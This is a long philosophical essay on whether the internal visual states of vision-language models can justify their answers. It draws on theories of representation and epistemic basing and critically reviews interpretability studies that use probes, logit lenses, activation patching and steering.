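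According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller hold that a state has nonconceptual content exactly when a mechanism sealed off from the subject's other knowledge produces it. In the standard VLM design, this test would favour states in the vision encoder, which receives no input from the language model. It would be less likely to include image tokens deep inside the language model, because they have already passed through layers trained on a vast amount of text. The representation of the same patch of banana might therefore have nonconceptual content at one stage but not at a later one.

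Alston's positive account is harder to extend to a VLM. It concerns how objects look to a conscious subject, so it doesn't apply if nothing looks any way to a VLM. His criticism of Davidson still applies, because it doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness. The fact that a state causes an answer doesn't prevent it from also justifying that answer.

The content that Martinis describes seems to suit image tokens well. At the dog's patches in GLM-5.2, the Jacobian lens gave "dog", a single general term like her "Dog!". This is limited evidence, because the lens scores only single words and could not have returned a sentence. Martinis also requires the state to have assertoric force, which means that it presents things as really being so. Some philosophers define this force by its function, as a readiness to take the content for granted when reasoning from it, and a VLM's visual state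 might meet that definition. But Martinis ties the force of perception to conscious experience, so on her account a visual state with the right content could still fail to be a reason.

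## Whether the internal states represent what is in the picture

Philosophers who accept that a wordless state can be a reason still require it to have content. A visual state can support "the banana is blue" only if it is about the banana, or at least about something blue in a particular place. Activations in a VLM vary with the picture, and researchers can often work out from them what the picture shows. This doesn't by itself show that the activations are about the picture, since tree rings vary with rainfall without being about rain.

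### Information, representation and reference

A state carries information about a fact if it correlates with that fact, usually because of some causal link. For example, a state s carries information that the banana is blue if P(blue | s) is higher than P(blue). Information in this sense is everywhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of smoke, which carries information about fire without meaning anything. Smoke also can't be wrong. If a theatre's smoke machine makes someone in the audience think there is a fire, the mistake is that person's.

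A representation can be wrong. For example, cells in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges in the scene, and evolution preserved them because of this response. Their function is therefore to indicate edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing or property it picks out. It doesn't require accuracy, since a badly drawn map of Paris is still a map of Paris. A visual state could get a banana's colour wrong and still refer to the banana. It could also represent blue at one patch of the image without referring to any particular fruit.

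An invented case shows how a probe can succeed where there is no representation. Developers train a vision encoder on photographs from two cameras, whose sensors leave slightly different noise in their images. Both cameras took the same kinds of scene, so the noise didn't help in training. A researcher then fits a linear probe to the encoder's activations, and it identifies the camera correctly in 95% of new photographs. The activations carry information about the camera, but training didn't select them for carrying it, and no later layer uses it. If someone adds the second camera's noise to a photograph from the first, the probe will give the wrong camera. The encoder won't have misrepresented the camera, because none of its states had the function of indicating which camera took the photograph. Only the probe had that function, which it got from the researcher's labels.

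### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Harnad's question about symbols to the vectors in a neural network, and call this the vector grounding problem. They note that researchers often use "grounding" to mean connecting a representation to another representation, such as a sensory image, a related word, an understanding that two speakers share, or an entry in a database. None of these solves the problem, because each leaves unexplained how the second representation comes to be about the world. Harnad's own appeal to sensory representations has the same gap. That leaves referential grounding, the direct connection between a representation and what it represents. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the problem is still unsolved but agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters.

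It follows that linking the word "banana" to an image token doesn't by itself make either of them about bananas.

To explain referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière use philosophical theories of mental states in animals and people. In the version of their paper published in February 2026, they set two conditions for a state to represent a thing. The state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets the first condition with respect to fire, but the second makes error possible, since a state with a function can fail to perform it. The state doesn't have to be right most of the time. A prey animal may signal "predator" at every rustle, because a false alarm harms it much less than a miss, and the signal still represents predators.

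They also consider whether a match in structure would be enough. After researchers showed GPT-3, a text-only model, the numerical codes for some colour words, it could produce fairly good codes for others. Its internal arrangement of colour words apparently resembles the arrangement of the colours. But anyone can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so a resemblance can help only if the other two conditions are also met.

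Image input is not necessary on this account. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and the world shaped what they wrote. This causal chain is long, but so is the one between most people and enriched uranium. They can think about uranium even though they have only heard of it from others. Further training provides the history of selection. Developers usually train chatbots on human ratings, and raters reward true answers, so internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. For example, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, since this is a good way to predict the moves.

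Image input is not sufficient either. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do, and a network that learns to continue such recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of the pitch and the feel of a kick, but its task would still be to predict the next stretch of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next word. Reflecting on the paper on a philosophy blog in 2026, they write that a model with pixel input needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space".

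Two readers of the blog objected. One held that meaning always enters from outside, through the people who write the data and set the targets, and that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything, and they say explicitly that a system can have states with content and have no mind. The other reader, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, like those that hold an oven at a set temperature, so that the controllers' states guide successful behaviour. This objection is harder to answer, because the account probably has to allow that such a controller represents temperature in a minimal way. If it does, representing something is a fairly easy requirement for a visual state to meet on the way to being a reason.

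### An encoder trained on captions

Coelho Mollo and Millière applied their test to CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Many VLMs use its image encoder. They concluded in 2023 that CLIP fails the second condition, because its training doesn't test the encoder against the world. If a picture of a blue banana is captioned "a ripe yellow banana", training moves the vectors for the picture and caption closer together, just as it would if the caption were true.

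The same is true when developers train a VLM to produce captions. The quantity they minimise is

loss = −Σ log p(next caption word | earlier caption words, image)

and it contains the image and the caption, with no separate term for whether the caption is true.

This verdict on CLIP seems too strict, given what they say about board games. They say that a network acquires the function of tracking the board because this helps it with prediction, its official task. Most captions are roughly true, so tracking bananas likewise helps match pictures with captions that mention bananas. An encoder state that responds to bananas may well have survived training for that reason, which is all the second condition, as they now put it, appears to require. They could answer that the rules of a game determine which moves are legal, whereas a false caption can still be the right match. But natural selection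 also favored frogs that caught food, whether or not each dark speck was a fly, and most theories of this kind still allow that the frog's visual states represent something in its surroundings.

It is also hard to say *what* the frog's states represent, because flies, food and small dark moving things all occurred together in the frog's history. For an encoder, the candidates include bananas, banana-shaped patterns of pixels, and pictures that people caption with the word "banana".

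In the blue banana example, the fruit in front of the camera was yellow, and someone recoloured the photograph afterwards. The visual state misrepresents the fruit if its function is to indicate the fruit's colour, but it is accurate if its function is to indicate the colour in the picture. The two colours match in ordinary photographs, so the training history gives little reason to prefer either reading. But people who ask a VLM about a picture mostly want to know what the picture shows, and the answer "blue" makes most sense as a claim about the banana as depicted.

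Later training can strengthen the case that a VLM's internal states represent what is in the picture. If raters check the VLM's answers against the picture, its states survive training partly because they help produce answers that are true of pictures. This may not apply to every part of the model. SayCan is a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's successes ground the language model, because its developers didn't train the language model on them. By the same reasoning, an encoder that developers keep fixed would gain no new function from training elsewhere in the VLM, but image tokens that have passed through trained layers would gain one. However, developers choose encoders that work well in VLMs, and this is also a kind of selection.

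The clearest positive cases in their later reflections are models trained on images, language and robot movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot's actions succeed. The states may still not match human concepts. A model could track a feature of pictures that is useful for prediction but has no name in any language, and "blue" would then be only our nearest word for that feature.

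### What researchers have read from image tokens

If a visual state represents a banana, we should be able to find that content in the activations. In 2024, Jiang et al. and Neo et al. applied the logit lens, by then a common way to look for words in image tokens. They could read the names of objects in the picture in later layers, and this helped reduce hallucinated objects. These studies covered few models, and the tokens mostly looked unreadable near the input.

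Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, argue that much of this unreadability comes from the tool. Instead of the output vectors for single words, which the logit lens uses, they compare an image token with the vectors that words have while the language model is processing them in a phrase. They first ran about three million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model, and stored vectors for the words at eight layers (at most 20 per vocabulary entry per layer). For an image token with vector h, they then computed its cosine similarity with each stored vector r,

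sim(h, r) = h·r / (|h||r|)

and took the five most similar. Each stored vector comes with its phrase, so the result for a patch of a church tower might be "clocks" as it occurs in "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored vector may come from a different layer than h does.

To score the method, they gave GPT-5 the five words and the picture, with the patch and its neighbours outlined. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. GPT-5's judgements matched their own in 84% of the 1,020 cases they checked. The criterion is lenient, because a word could fit by naming something visible, by being loosely related in meaning, or by naming something elsewhere in the picture. With a projector trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of tokens passed, which gives a rough floor.

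Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained only the projector, on long captions. They also tested six existing VLMs. Averaged over all 15 models and the layers they examined, their method, LatentLens, made 68% of image tokens interpretable, against 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the language model's input vectors for words. In their own nine models, the LatentLens share was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, including the first. It varied far more among the existing models, reaching 86% in Molmo-7B-D but only 33% to 35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues claim in their abstract that most tokens are interpretable in all the models, but in these last two fewer than half were.

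The logit lens does badly here partly because earlier layers may not share the last layer's coordinates. Image tokens entering the language model resemble the vectors that words have in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than they resemble raw word vectors. The logit lens also returns a likely *next* word, which can differ from the token's content. On a picture containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" at that patch, while the logit lens returned "potato". The captioning loss covers only the caption's words, so that training does not reward sensible next-word predictions at the image positions. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer before reading off the output, hardly improved on the logit lens in the four models tested.

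These results show that image tokens lie close to text states with related meanings. This is a relation between two sets of vectors, so it can't establish referential grounding, but it does help identify, though not very precisely, what content a token would have if it met the other conditions. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projector from a different random starting point, only about half of the five nearest words stayed the same, though the new ones were similar in meaning. The stored phrases also mostly name objects, which may make the tokens look more noun-like than they are.

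Another of their experiments bears on the condition about training history. They kept the CLIP encoder but trained the projector to answer only whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to about 38%, and the few words that still fitted were generic ones like "upper" and "background". The encoder received the same kind of pictures as before, so its activations carried the same information, but changing the projector's task changed the content that anyone could read from the image tokens. A theory that ties content to training history would predict this, although a projector might also just discard whatever its task doesn't need.

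DINOv2's developers trained it without any text, but its tokens were still highly readable once a projector had learned from captions. The encoder had therefore already separated many of the things that people name.

Krojer and colleagues say plainly that they haven't studied whether the content they read affects what the VLM goes on to output.

### How much of the picture reaches the answer

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) examined the position where the model produces its first word. They showed three VLMs (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6 with a 7B language model) computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. They asked questions of the form "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" and instructed the models to reply in one word. They then trained small nonlinear probes to recover facts about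 the scene from several stages of the computation.

The fullest stage is the residual stream at the answer position, where they report the best layer. Next come the scores that a tuned lens gives to "yes" and "no" across all the layers. The last stage is the final logits, either for the top two words only or for the top 30 to 40. For Qwen3-VL the probes had these accuracies on scenes that contained the object in question:

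| Stage | Object's colour | Object's shape | Colours of other objects | Shapes of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 83% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| "Yes" and "no" scores across layers | 65% | 96% | 64% | 71% |
| Top 30–40 final logits | 84% | 94% | 64% | 67% |
| Top two final logits | 16% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Guessing | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The probes' results for the other objects fall short of Fedzechkina and colleagues' description of the residual stream as an oracle that retains everything about the scene. For these objects' material (metal or rubber), the probes reached only 55% to 59% accuracy in the three models, where guessing gives 50%. Still, a surprising amount of information survives, including properties of the object that the question never mentioned, such as its size. The probes got worse again with several hundred logits. The larger sets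 of logits include the smaller ones, so this decline must come from the probes having too little data for so many inputs, not from lost information.

The other objects resemble the case of the two cameras. Information about these objects is present at the answer position, but according to Fedzechkina and colleagues it doesn't in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". Unlike in the camera case, however, VLM training rewards answers about cubes and colours, and the same models can answer a question about one of the other objects. So the states may well represent a red cube in the background even when the answer to this question doesn't depend on it, but the probe result alone can't show whether they do.

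### Whether the output is something that can be justified

Suppose a vision-language model's visual states represent the banana as blue. They can be the model's reason for answering "blue" only if the model is making something like a claim when it answers, because otherwise there is nothing for them to justify.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that the outputs of language models have no meaning of their own. In their view, meaning is a relation between words and what someone intends to communicate with them, and a system that has learned only from the form of text has no access to those intentions. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually starts replying. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the islanders may never notice. The octopus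 has never encountered a coconut, and intuitively any message it sends about coconuts means nothing beyond what the islanders read into it.

Unlike the octopus, a VLM receives pictures, but this doesn't give it intentions. A better reply is that words can have a meaning without anyone intending it on that occasion. If the wind carries a "wet paint" sign to a dry bench, the sign still means that the paint is wet. A VLM's sentence could likewise have its ordinary English meaning because of how people use those words. But having a meaning isn't enough to make a sentence justified or unjustified. Nobody would call the sign on the bench unjustified, even though it is false. For the model's sentence to be either, the model must in some sense take the banana to be blue, which requires a belief or something that works like one.

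In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned against assuming that a VLM's internal states represent what is in the picture. He pointed out that if a VLM outputs "dog" for a picture of a dog, the word may depend on a kennel in the picture, because kennels usually go with dogs. He described the relation between image and words as mere correlation, unlike the causal relations between people's words and the world they share. This is too strong if taken literally, because changing the image does change the words. But that doesn't show which feature of the image is responsible, so Shanahan's caution is justified on this point. He also thought that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. A VLM that answers one question about one photograph has little opportunity to do this.

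In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models satisfy important conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation, including those based on information, causes, structure and function. They also reject the argument that a system without senses can't have representations. But they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. For a VLM, one relevant sign would be whether its answer about an object's colour stays consistent across other questions. A model that outputs "blue" when the user asks for a fruit's colour, then describes the same fruit as a ripe yellow banana in the next sentence, doesn't have a stable disposition to treat it as blue.

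In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain the internal mechanisms of AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His central challenge is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. For the blue banana, an entry might be that the model believes, with high confidence, that the banana is blue. LatentLens is still far from producing such a record. It returns words in phrases, and "blue" near "banana" isn't yet the proposition that the banana is blue. It also doesn't distinguish believing a proposition from having any other attitude to it.

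That last gap is the basis of an objection to the whole programme. A model might contain the content "the banana is blue" because it takes the banana to be blue, because the user has just said so, or because the prompt asked it to imagine a blue banana. These cases differ in what the model does with the content, so researchers would need behavioural evidence to tell them apart. A probe for belief would also depend on such evidence, since someone would have to use behaviour to label the examples as beliefs. Chalmers's supporters could fairly reply that a full account of the mechanism includes each state's effects on later layers and on the output. But researchers would still have to decide which of those effects amount to treating the content as true, and behaviour is their only guide to that. In the scenes that Fedzechkina and colleagues used, a probe that recovers "red" for a cube in the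 background doesn't show whether the model takes the cube to be red. Better evidence would come from asking about the cube, altering the activations that carry its colour, and checking whether the answer changes.

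## Whether the answer is based on the visual state

A VLM could have a visual state that represents the banana as blue, yet output "blue" for an unrelated reason. For example, the user's question might have mentioned a blue fruit. The output would then not be based on the visual state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, but that this isn't enough to justify it, since people also base beliefs on bad reasons.

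### Theories of basing

Suppose a woman reaches a bus stop, sees nobody waiting and comes to believe that the bus has gone. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes four accounts of what makes the empty stop her reason for that belief. On the causal account, it's her reason if seeing it caused the belief. On the dispositional account, it's her reason, roughly, if she would revise or give up the belief if she lost that reason, for example by finding out that she was at the wrong stop. The doxastic account requires that the empty stop seem to her a good reason for the belief. On the last account, it's her reason if she would cite it when asked to defend the belief.

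The dispositional account is close to a simple counterfactual test, by which a belief is based on a reason if the person would not hold the belief without that reason. This test can give the wrong result when a person has two sufficient reasons. If someone saw an empty bus stop and also saw the bus turn the corner, she would believe the bus had gone even if she had not seen the empty stop, yet both may be her reasons.

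Forgotten reasons are another difficulty. Someone may believe that tigers are native to Asia but not remember where she learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the view that her belief is still based on whatever first caused it, and the opposing intuition that nobody can be justified without having a reason now. A VLM's language prior is similar. The model tends towards "yellow" because of many sentences about bananas in its training text, none of which are in its current input. So "yellow" may have a basis of a kind, which is decent for a question about bananas in general but bad for a question about this picture.

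The causal account is the easiest to apply to a VLM because patching and steering test causation directly. Kevin McCain's version suits these methods especially well. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains that he relies on an interventionist account of causation. Roughly, this means that one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Overwriting a model's activations is such a change.

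The doxastic account requires more, since the model would have to take its visual state to be a good reason for its answer. Some philosophers accept this requirement because of a case of Keith Lehrer's, in which a tarot reading convinces a lawyer that his client is innocent. The lawyer then works through the evidence and sees that it proves innocence, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. If he nevertheless knows that the client is innocent, as Lehrer thought, then recognising good evidence can matter more than being moved by it. Many people don't share Lehrer's intuition. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a case against the requirement, in which the patrons of a bar receive subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels and come to believe this. They don't know that the messages exist, so they can't take them to be good reasons. But if the patrons respond to such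 messages reliably, it's plausible that they know the bar sells hot pretzels, and that this knowledge is based on the messages.

A VLM is more like the drinkers than the lawyer. The model's defence of its answer is useful only if its reports about itself are accurate. Researchers test this separately, for instance by injecting a concept and asking the model whether it notices.

Moore (2023) argues that beliefs can't be based on brain processing, because basing is a relation between mental states at the psychological level. By the same reasoning, a model's answer couldn't be based on a vector of activations, whatever patching shows. One could reply that "a state that represents the banana as blue" is already a psychological description, or nearly one. But this reply works only if the state has that content, which patching can't establish.

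### Deviant causal chains

The most common objection to causal theories is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Silvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This belief rattles him, and he drops his tea, scalds his leg and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Silvia is one of the causes of his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for it.

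Requiring that the cause also support the belief isn't enough either. It excludes the Silvia case, because seeing her is no evidence of a sore leg, but it doesn't exclude others. Suppose a man reads a letter proving that his business partner is cheating him. The shock makes him paranoid, and he comes to think that everyone he knows is cheating him, including his partner. He would have thought the same if the letter had exposed somebody else. The letter caused his belief about his partner and supports it, but he doesn't hold the belief on the basis of what the letter proves.

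*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* calls it a vexed problem to say which kinds of causation count. According to Blake-Turner, causal theorists have begun to appeal to dispositions. The idea is roughly that a reason must produce the belief through the person's disposition to respond to reasons of that kind. The shocked man's paranoia isn't such a disposition.

Steering raises the same problem in a VLM. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B an image of a simulated street with one man crossing it and asked for a brief description. They then repeated the run, adding a direction at the image tokens in the first layer of the language model. A linear probe had learned this direction as the difference between one person and two. The new description mentioned "a man and a woman"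 on the road.

The added direction caused the answer and, if we take it to represent two people, also supports it. The answer can be based on the direction even though the researchers put it there, just as a person who hallucinates a second pedestrian can base a belief on the hallucination. Whether it is depends on how the direction led to the answer. If the direction had worked by raising the score of the word "two" at the output, whatever else the model had computed, the case would resemble the letter. The description counts against this because it mentions a woman, and the researchers added nothing that represents a woman. The later layers apparently processed the altered tokens much as they would process a picture of two people.

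Theodoridis and colleagues' example with a truck's blinker is less convincing. In VST-RL, a model of under 4 billion parameters trained for spatial tasks, they changed "left" to "right" by adding a direction at layer 27, both at the image tokens and at the last position. At the last position, the direction may just have made "right" more likely as the next word. They also say the rest of each description remains accurate, but when they steered a person out of a scene in Ovis2.5-2B, a stop sign in the description became a yield sign.

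### The contest between "blue" and "yellow"

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that when a VLM answers "yellow" about a blue banana, information about the blue color has usually reached the language model, but the prior that bananas are yellow overrides it. They call this arbitration failure and distinguish it from perceptual blindness, in which the color information never reaches the language model. If they are right, these models usually have a state that supports the correct answer but base their answer on the prior instead.

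Their pictures come from an existing dataset with 493 objects in the wrong colour and 727 scenes that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. The ten models have up to 72 billion parameters and include several versions of LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, along with BLIP-2 and DeepSeek-Janus-Pro. For each picture, they applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer. They compared the highest score among six spellings of the image answer ("blue", "Blue" and so on) with the highest score among six spellings of the prior answer. The crossover is the first layer where the image answer scores higher both at that layer and at the next.

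For colour, the average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. An early crossover didn't mean better answers. LLaVA-OneVision crossed at 60% and ended with the image answer ahead on 96% of the pictures, while the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 crossed at 66% and managed only 58%. These are the colour results for the three families that they tested at two sizes, with two further measurements (a distance ratio and a count of flips) that need some explanation:

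| Model | Image answer ahead at the end | Crossover depth | Distance ratio | Flips per 100, all positions patched | Flips per 100, image tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7B | 91% | 42% | 1.20 | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 13B | 91% | 52% | 0.81 | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 75% | 71% | 1.02 | 82 | 57 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 96% | 57% | 0.96 | 84 | 84 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 58% | 66% | 0.96 | 63 | 51 |
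| InternVL2, 26B | 87% | 37% | 0.99 | 72 | 72 |

The size results are weaker evidence. When the question changed from which object is bigger to which is smaller, the models' choices agreed with their earlier ones only 48% to 54% of the time, which is about chance level. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were partly reacting to keywords. The crossover also depends on logit lens readings from the middle layers, which are often inaccurate.

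### Whether the blue is there when the answer is "yellow"

To compare successes with failures, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the altered picture and on the normal one, and measured the distance between the two activation vectors at a layer somewhat before the crossover:

distance = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖

They then divided the average distance for pictures the model got right by the average for pictures it got wrong. If the failures came from weak encoding, this ratio should be well above 1. It was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. The difference wasn't statistically significant in six of them, and in three of the other four the average distance was larger for the failures. Some of these comparisons have little statistical power, though. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, had only 22 failures.

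A more basic problem is that the distance includes every difference between the two runs. Suppose each vector has two entries and only the first encodes colour. Differences of (4, 3) and (0, 5) both have length 5, but the second includes no difference in colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the distance measures "overall representational divergence".

Their linear probes are meant to fill the gap. In the seven models with reported probe results, the probes reached an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and about 0.99 or higher by the middle. Their average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between successes and failures. This is better evidence than the distances, but it also has limits. The reported confidence is a single probability of "visual", so the probes seem to have separated altered pictures from normal ones, which a probe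 can do without telling blue from green. The paper says that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. In LLaVA-Next, the early confidence was close to chance for both successes (0.517) and failures (0.521), so their similarity means very little.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then ask what does predict success. Across the seven smaller models, the distance between activations had a rank correlation of only 0.198 with the success rate, while the score gap at the final layer had one of 0.847. The gap is

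gap = score("blue") − score("yellow")

and they count an answer as a success when the gap is above zero. So they found that models with a larger average gap have a gap above zero more often. It would be surprising if they didn't. A football team's average goal difference also correlates with how many matches it wins, but nobody would offer this as an explanation of why it wins. The low correlation for distance doesn't show much either, since there are only seven models and their typical distances differ almost fiftyfold, perhaps just because some networks work with larger numbers.

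The driving study offers a cleaner comparison. Theodoridis and colleagues tested five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, VST-3B in two versions, and DriveFusionQA). They made sets of simulated street scenes that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. For each scene, they took the final vector at the last position, after normalisation, which the output layer turns into word scores. They trained a probe on these vectors and compared its accuracy with the model's.

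In many cases the probe did much better than the model. For the blinkers at a distance of 5 metres, InternVL3.5's answers were close to chance and the probe was close to perfect. This is possible because a probe can use any direction in the vector, whereas the output layer has fixed rows for "left" and "right". Information along a direction in which those two rows don't differ is available to the probe but doesn't affect the model's choice between the words. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples of this one question, so its success shows only that the information is there. Even so, the model appears to have the information and base its answers on something else.

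They also found many failures of the other kind. Probes had trouble recovering a pedestrian's walking direction from almost any part of the models, and at 30 to 50 metres they were worse even at detecting whether a pedestrian was there. The claim that VLMs represent visual information well and only fail to use it may hold for large changes to a picture, such as recolouring a whole banana, but it doesn't hold for small or distant details.

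### Swapping the activations

To test for causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on altered pictures and replaced the activations at every position of one layer, chosen from the crossover analysis, with those from the normal pictures. Using 100 colour pictures per model, they found that the output changed from the image answer to the prior answer in 60% to 84% of cases. When they replaced only the activations at the last position, the output changed in 0% to 1% of cases.

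The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the normal and patched runs are the same calculation from the patched layer on, at least for the first word of the answer. If h is all the activations at that layer and g is everything the model computes after it, the normal run produces g(h of the yellow banana). The patched run starts with the blue banana, but the researchers overwrite its h with the h of the yellow banana, so it also produces g(h of the yellow banana). Patching at any other layer, or simply showing the model the yellow banana, would therefore give the same result. The flip rate is the share of pictures for which the model gives the image answer to the altered version and the usual answer to the normal one.

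Two more of the paper's conclusions fail for the same reason. A complete swap leaves nothing in place that could be redundant, so the cases without a flip don't point to redundancy across layers, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest they partly do. The patch also came from a normal picture, so it contained no blue that could push an answer towards "blue". The lack of flips towards the image answer in 900 attempts therefore doesn't confirm their claim that the influence runs in one direction.

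Patching only the image tokens tests whether the answer depends on the visual state, because the question's positions keep whatever information they have already taken from the blue banana. This produced almost all of the full effect in seven of the nine models, 81% of it in the smaller InternVL2 and 70% in the smaller Qwen2-VL. Patching only the text flipped at most 2% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the two lower figures to the architecture of small models, but these two models also have the latest crossovers, so the patch probably came later, when more of the colour information had already moved to the question's positions.

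The logit lens found "blue" overtaking "yellow" at the last position, but replacing that position's state with the one from the yellow-banana run hardly ever changed the answer. This result also needs careful interpretation, because later layers probably read the colour again from the image tokens, which the patch left unchanged. If so, the answer doesn't depend on what the last position holds at that layer, since the same information is still available elsewhere.

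So in these nine models, when the answer is "blue", it usually depends on the state of the image tokens around the middle of the network. The two pictures differ only in the object's colour and in any traces of editing, so the dependence must involve one of these. It is unclear whether the representation responsible is of blue, of a banana that isn't yellow, or of an object that looks wrong. Patching in the image tokens of a green banana would help to distinguish these, because only a representation of the particular colour should change the answer to "green".

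Patching also can't explain the failures that gave the paper its title. If a model already answers "yellow", patching in the states of a yellow banana doesn't change the answer.

Steering comes closer, since its aim was to turn wrong answers into right ones. In the 7- to 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-v1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between altered and normal pictures at every position. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features, and raised 50 features that were more active for altered pictures while lowering 50 that were less active. The best result was a gain of 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2, where 14 of 293 answers improved and 3 got worse. They report the best of five layers and tried several strengths, so some of this may be luck. (InternVL2 starts from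 83.6% here, against 58% in the crossover analysis, so the two parts must score answers differently.)

Steering worked best in early layers, and at the crossover layer in InternVL2 it gained 0.3 points or less. This fits awkwardly with the paper's conclusion, because if the early layers encoded the colour as well in failures as in successes, it's odd that strengthening the encoding there helps. Perhaps the encoding does matter somewhat. Or perhaps, since the added direction is an average over pictures altered to many different colours, it may indicate that something in the picture is unusual rather than represent blue.

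### Visual "thoughts" that make no difference

Some recent VLMs generate a few extra vectors, called latent tokens, before they answer. These are meant to work as intermediate visual steps, like picturing a shape as it turns. They lie outside the image tokens, so they aren't visual states in the sense used here, but they are an obvious candidate for what the answer is based on.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn) with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Developers train these models to produce latent tokens close to ideal ones, which they compute from a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture. Viveiros and colleagues let each model begin its latent step, then replaced the tokens with random noise, zeros, or ideal tokens from an unrelated picture. They also tried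 skipping the step. On BLINK and V\*, two tests of visual detail and spatial relations, every model stayed within 2 percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these replacements. LVR rose from 68% to 76% on BLINK when its tokens were all zeros. Some replacements lowered accuracy. For example, zeros cut one version of Monet from 76% to 41% on a third test, VisCoT, but skipping the step left it at 78%, so the model didn't need the tokens' content.

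Equal accuracy doesn't prove that each answer stayed the same, since gains and losses could cancel. The model might also have used both the latent tokens and the image, either of which could have been enough to produce the answer. The unrelated pictures make this less likely, because if a model relied on its latent tokens to any real extent, tokens from the wrong picture should have led it to some wrong answers. Ideal tokens didn't reliably help either.

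*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes how this can happen. The model can still attend to the original image tokens when it answers, so information from the image can reach the answer without passing through the latent tokens. The result is therefore evidence that the answer isn't based on the latent tokens, but it could still be based on the image.

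*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examined MVH, a different model of this kind. The content of the latent positions also made little difference here, and most of the accuracy gain from latent tokens didn't depend on it. The evidence suggested that this gain came from the special markers around those positions and the way attention passes through them. If so, the latent step helps cause the better answers, but what the tokens represent has little to do with it. This is a deviant chain in a real system, and comparing the model with and without latent tokens would not be enough to detect it.

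Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models ignore latent tokens because a crop adds nothing to a picture that already contains it. They retrained LanteRn in two ways to check. For one version they hid the relevant region of the input picture and left it visible only in the helper image. For the other they used puzzles in which the model must apply a rotation to a Tetris-like shape and choose among four answers, with a helper image that shows the rotation. The accuracies were:

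| Latent tokens at test time | Ordinary pictures | Relevant region hidden | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
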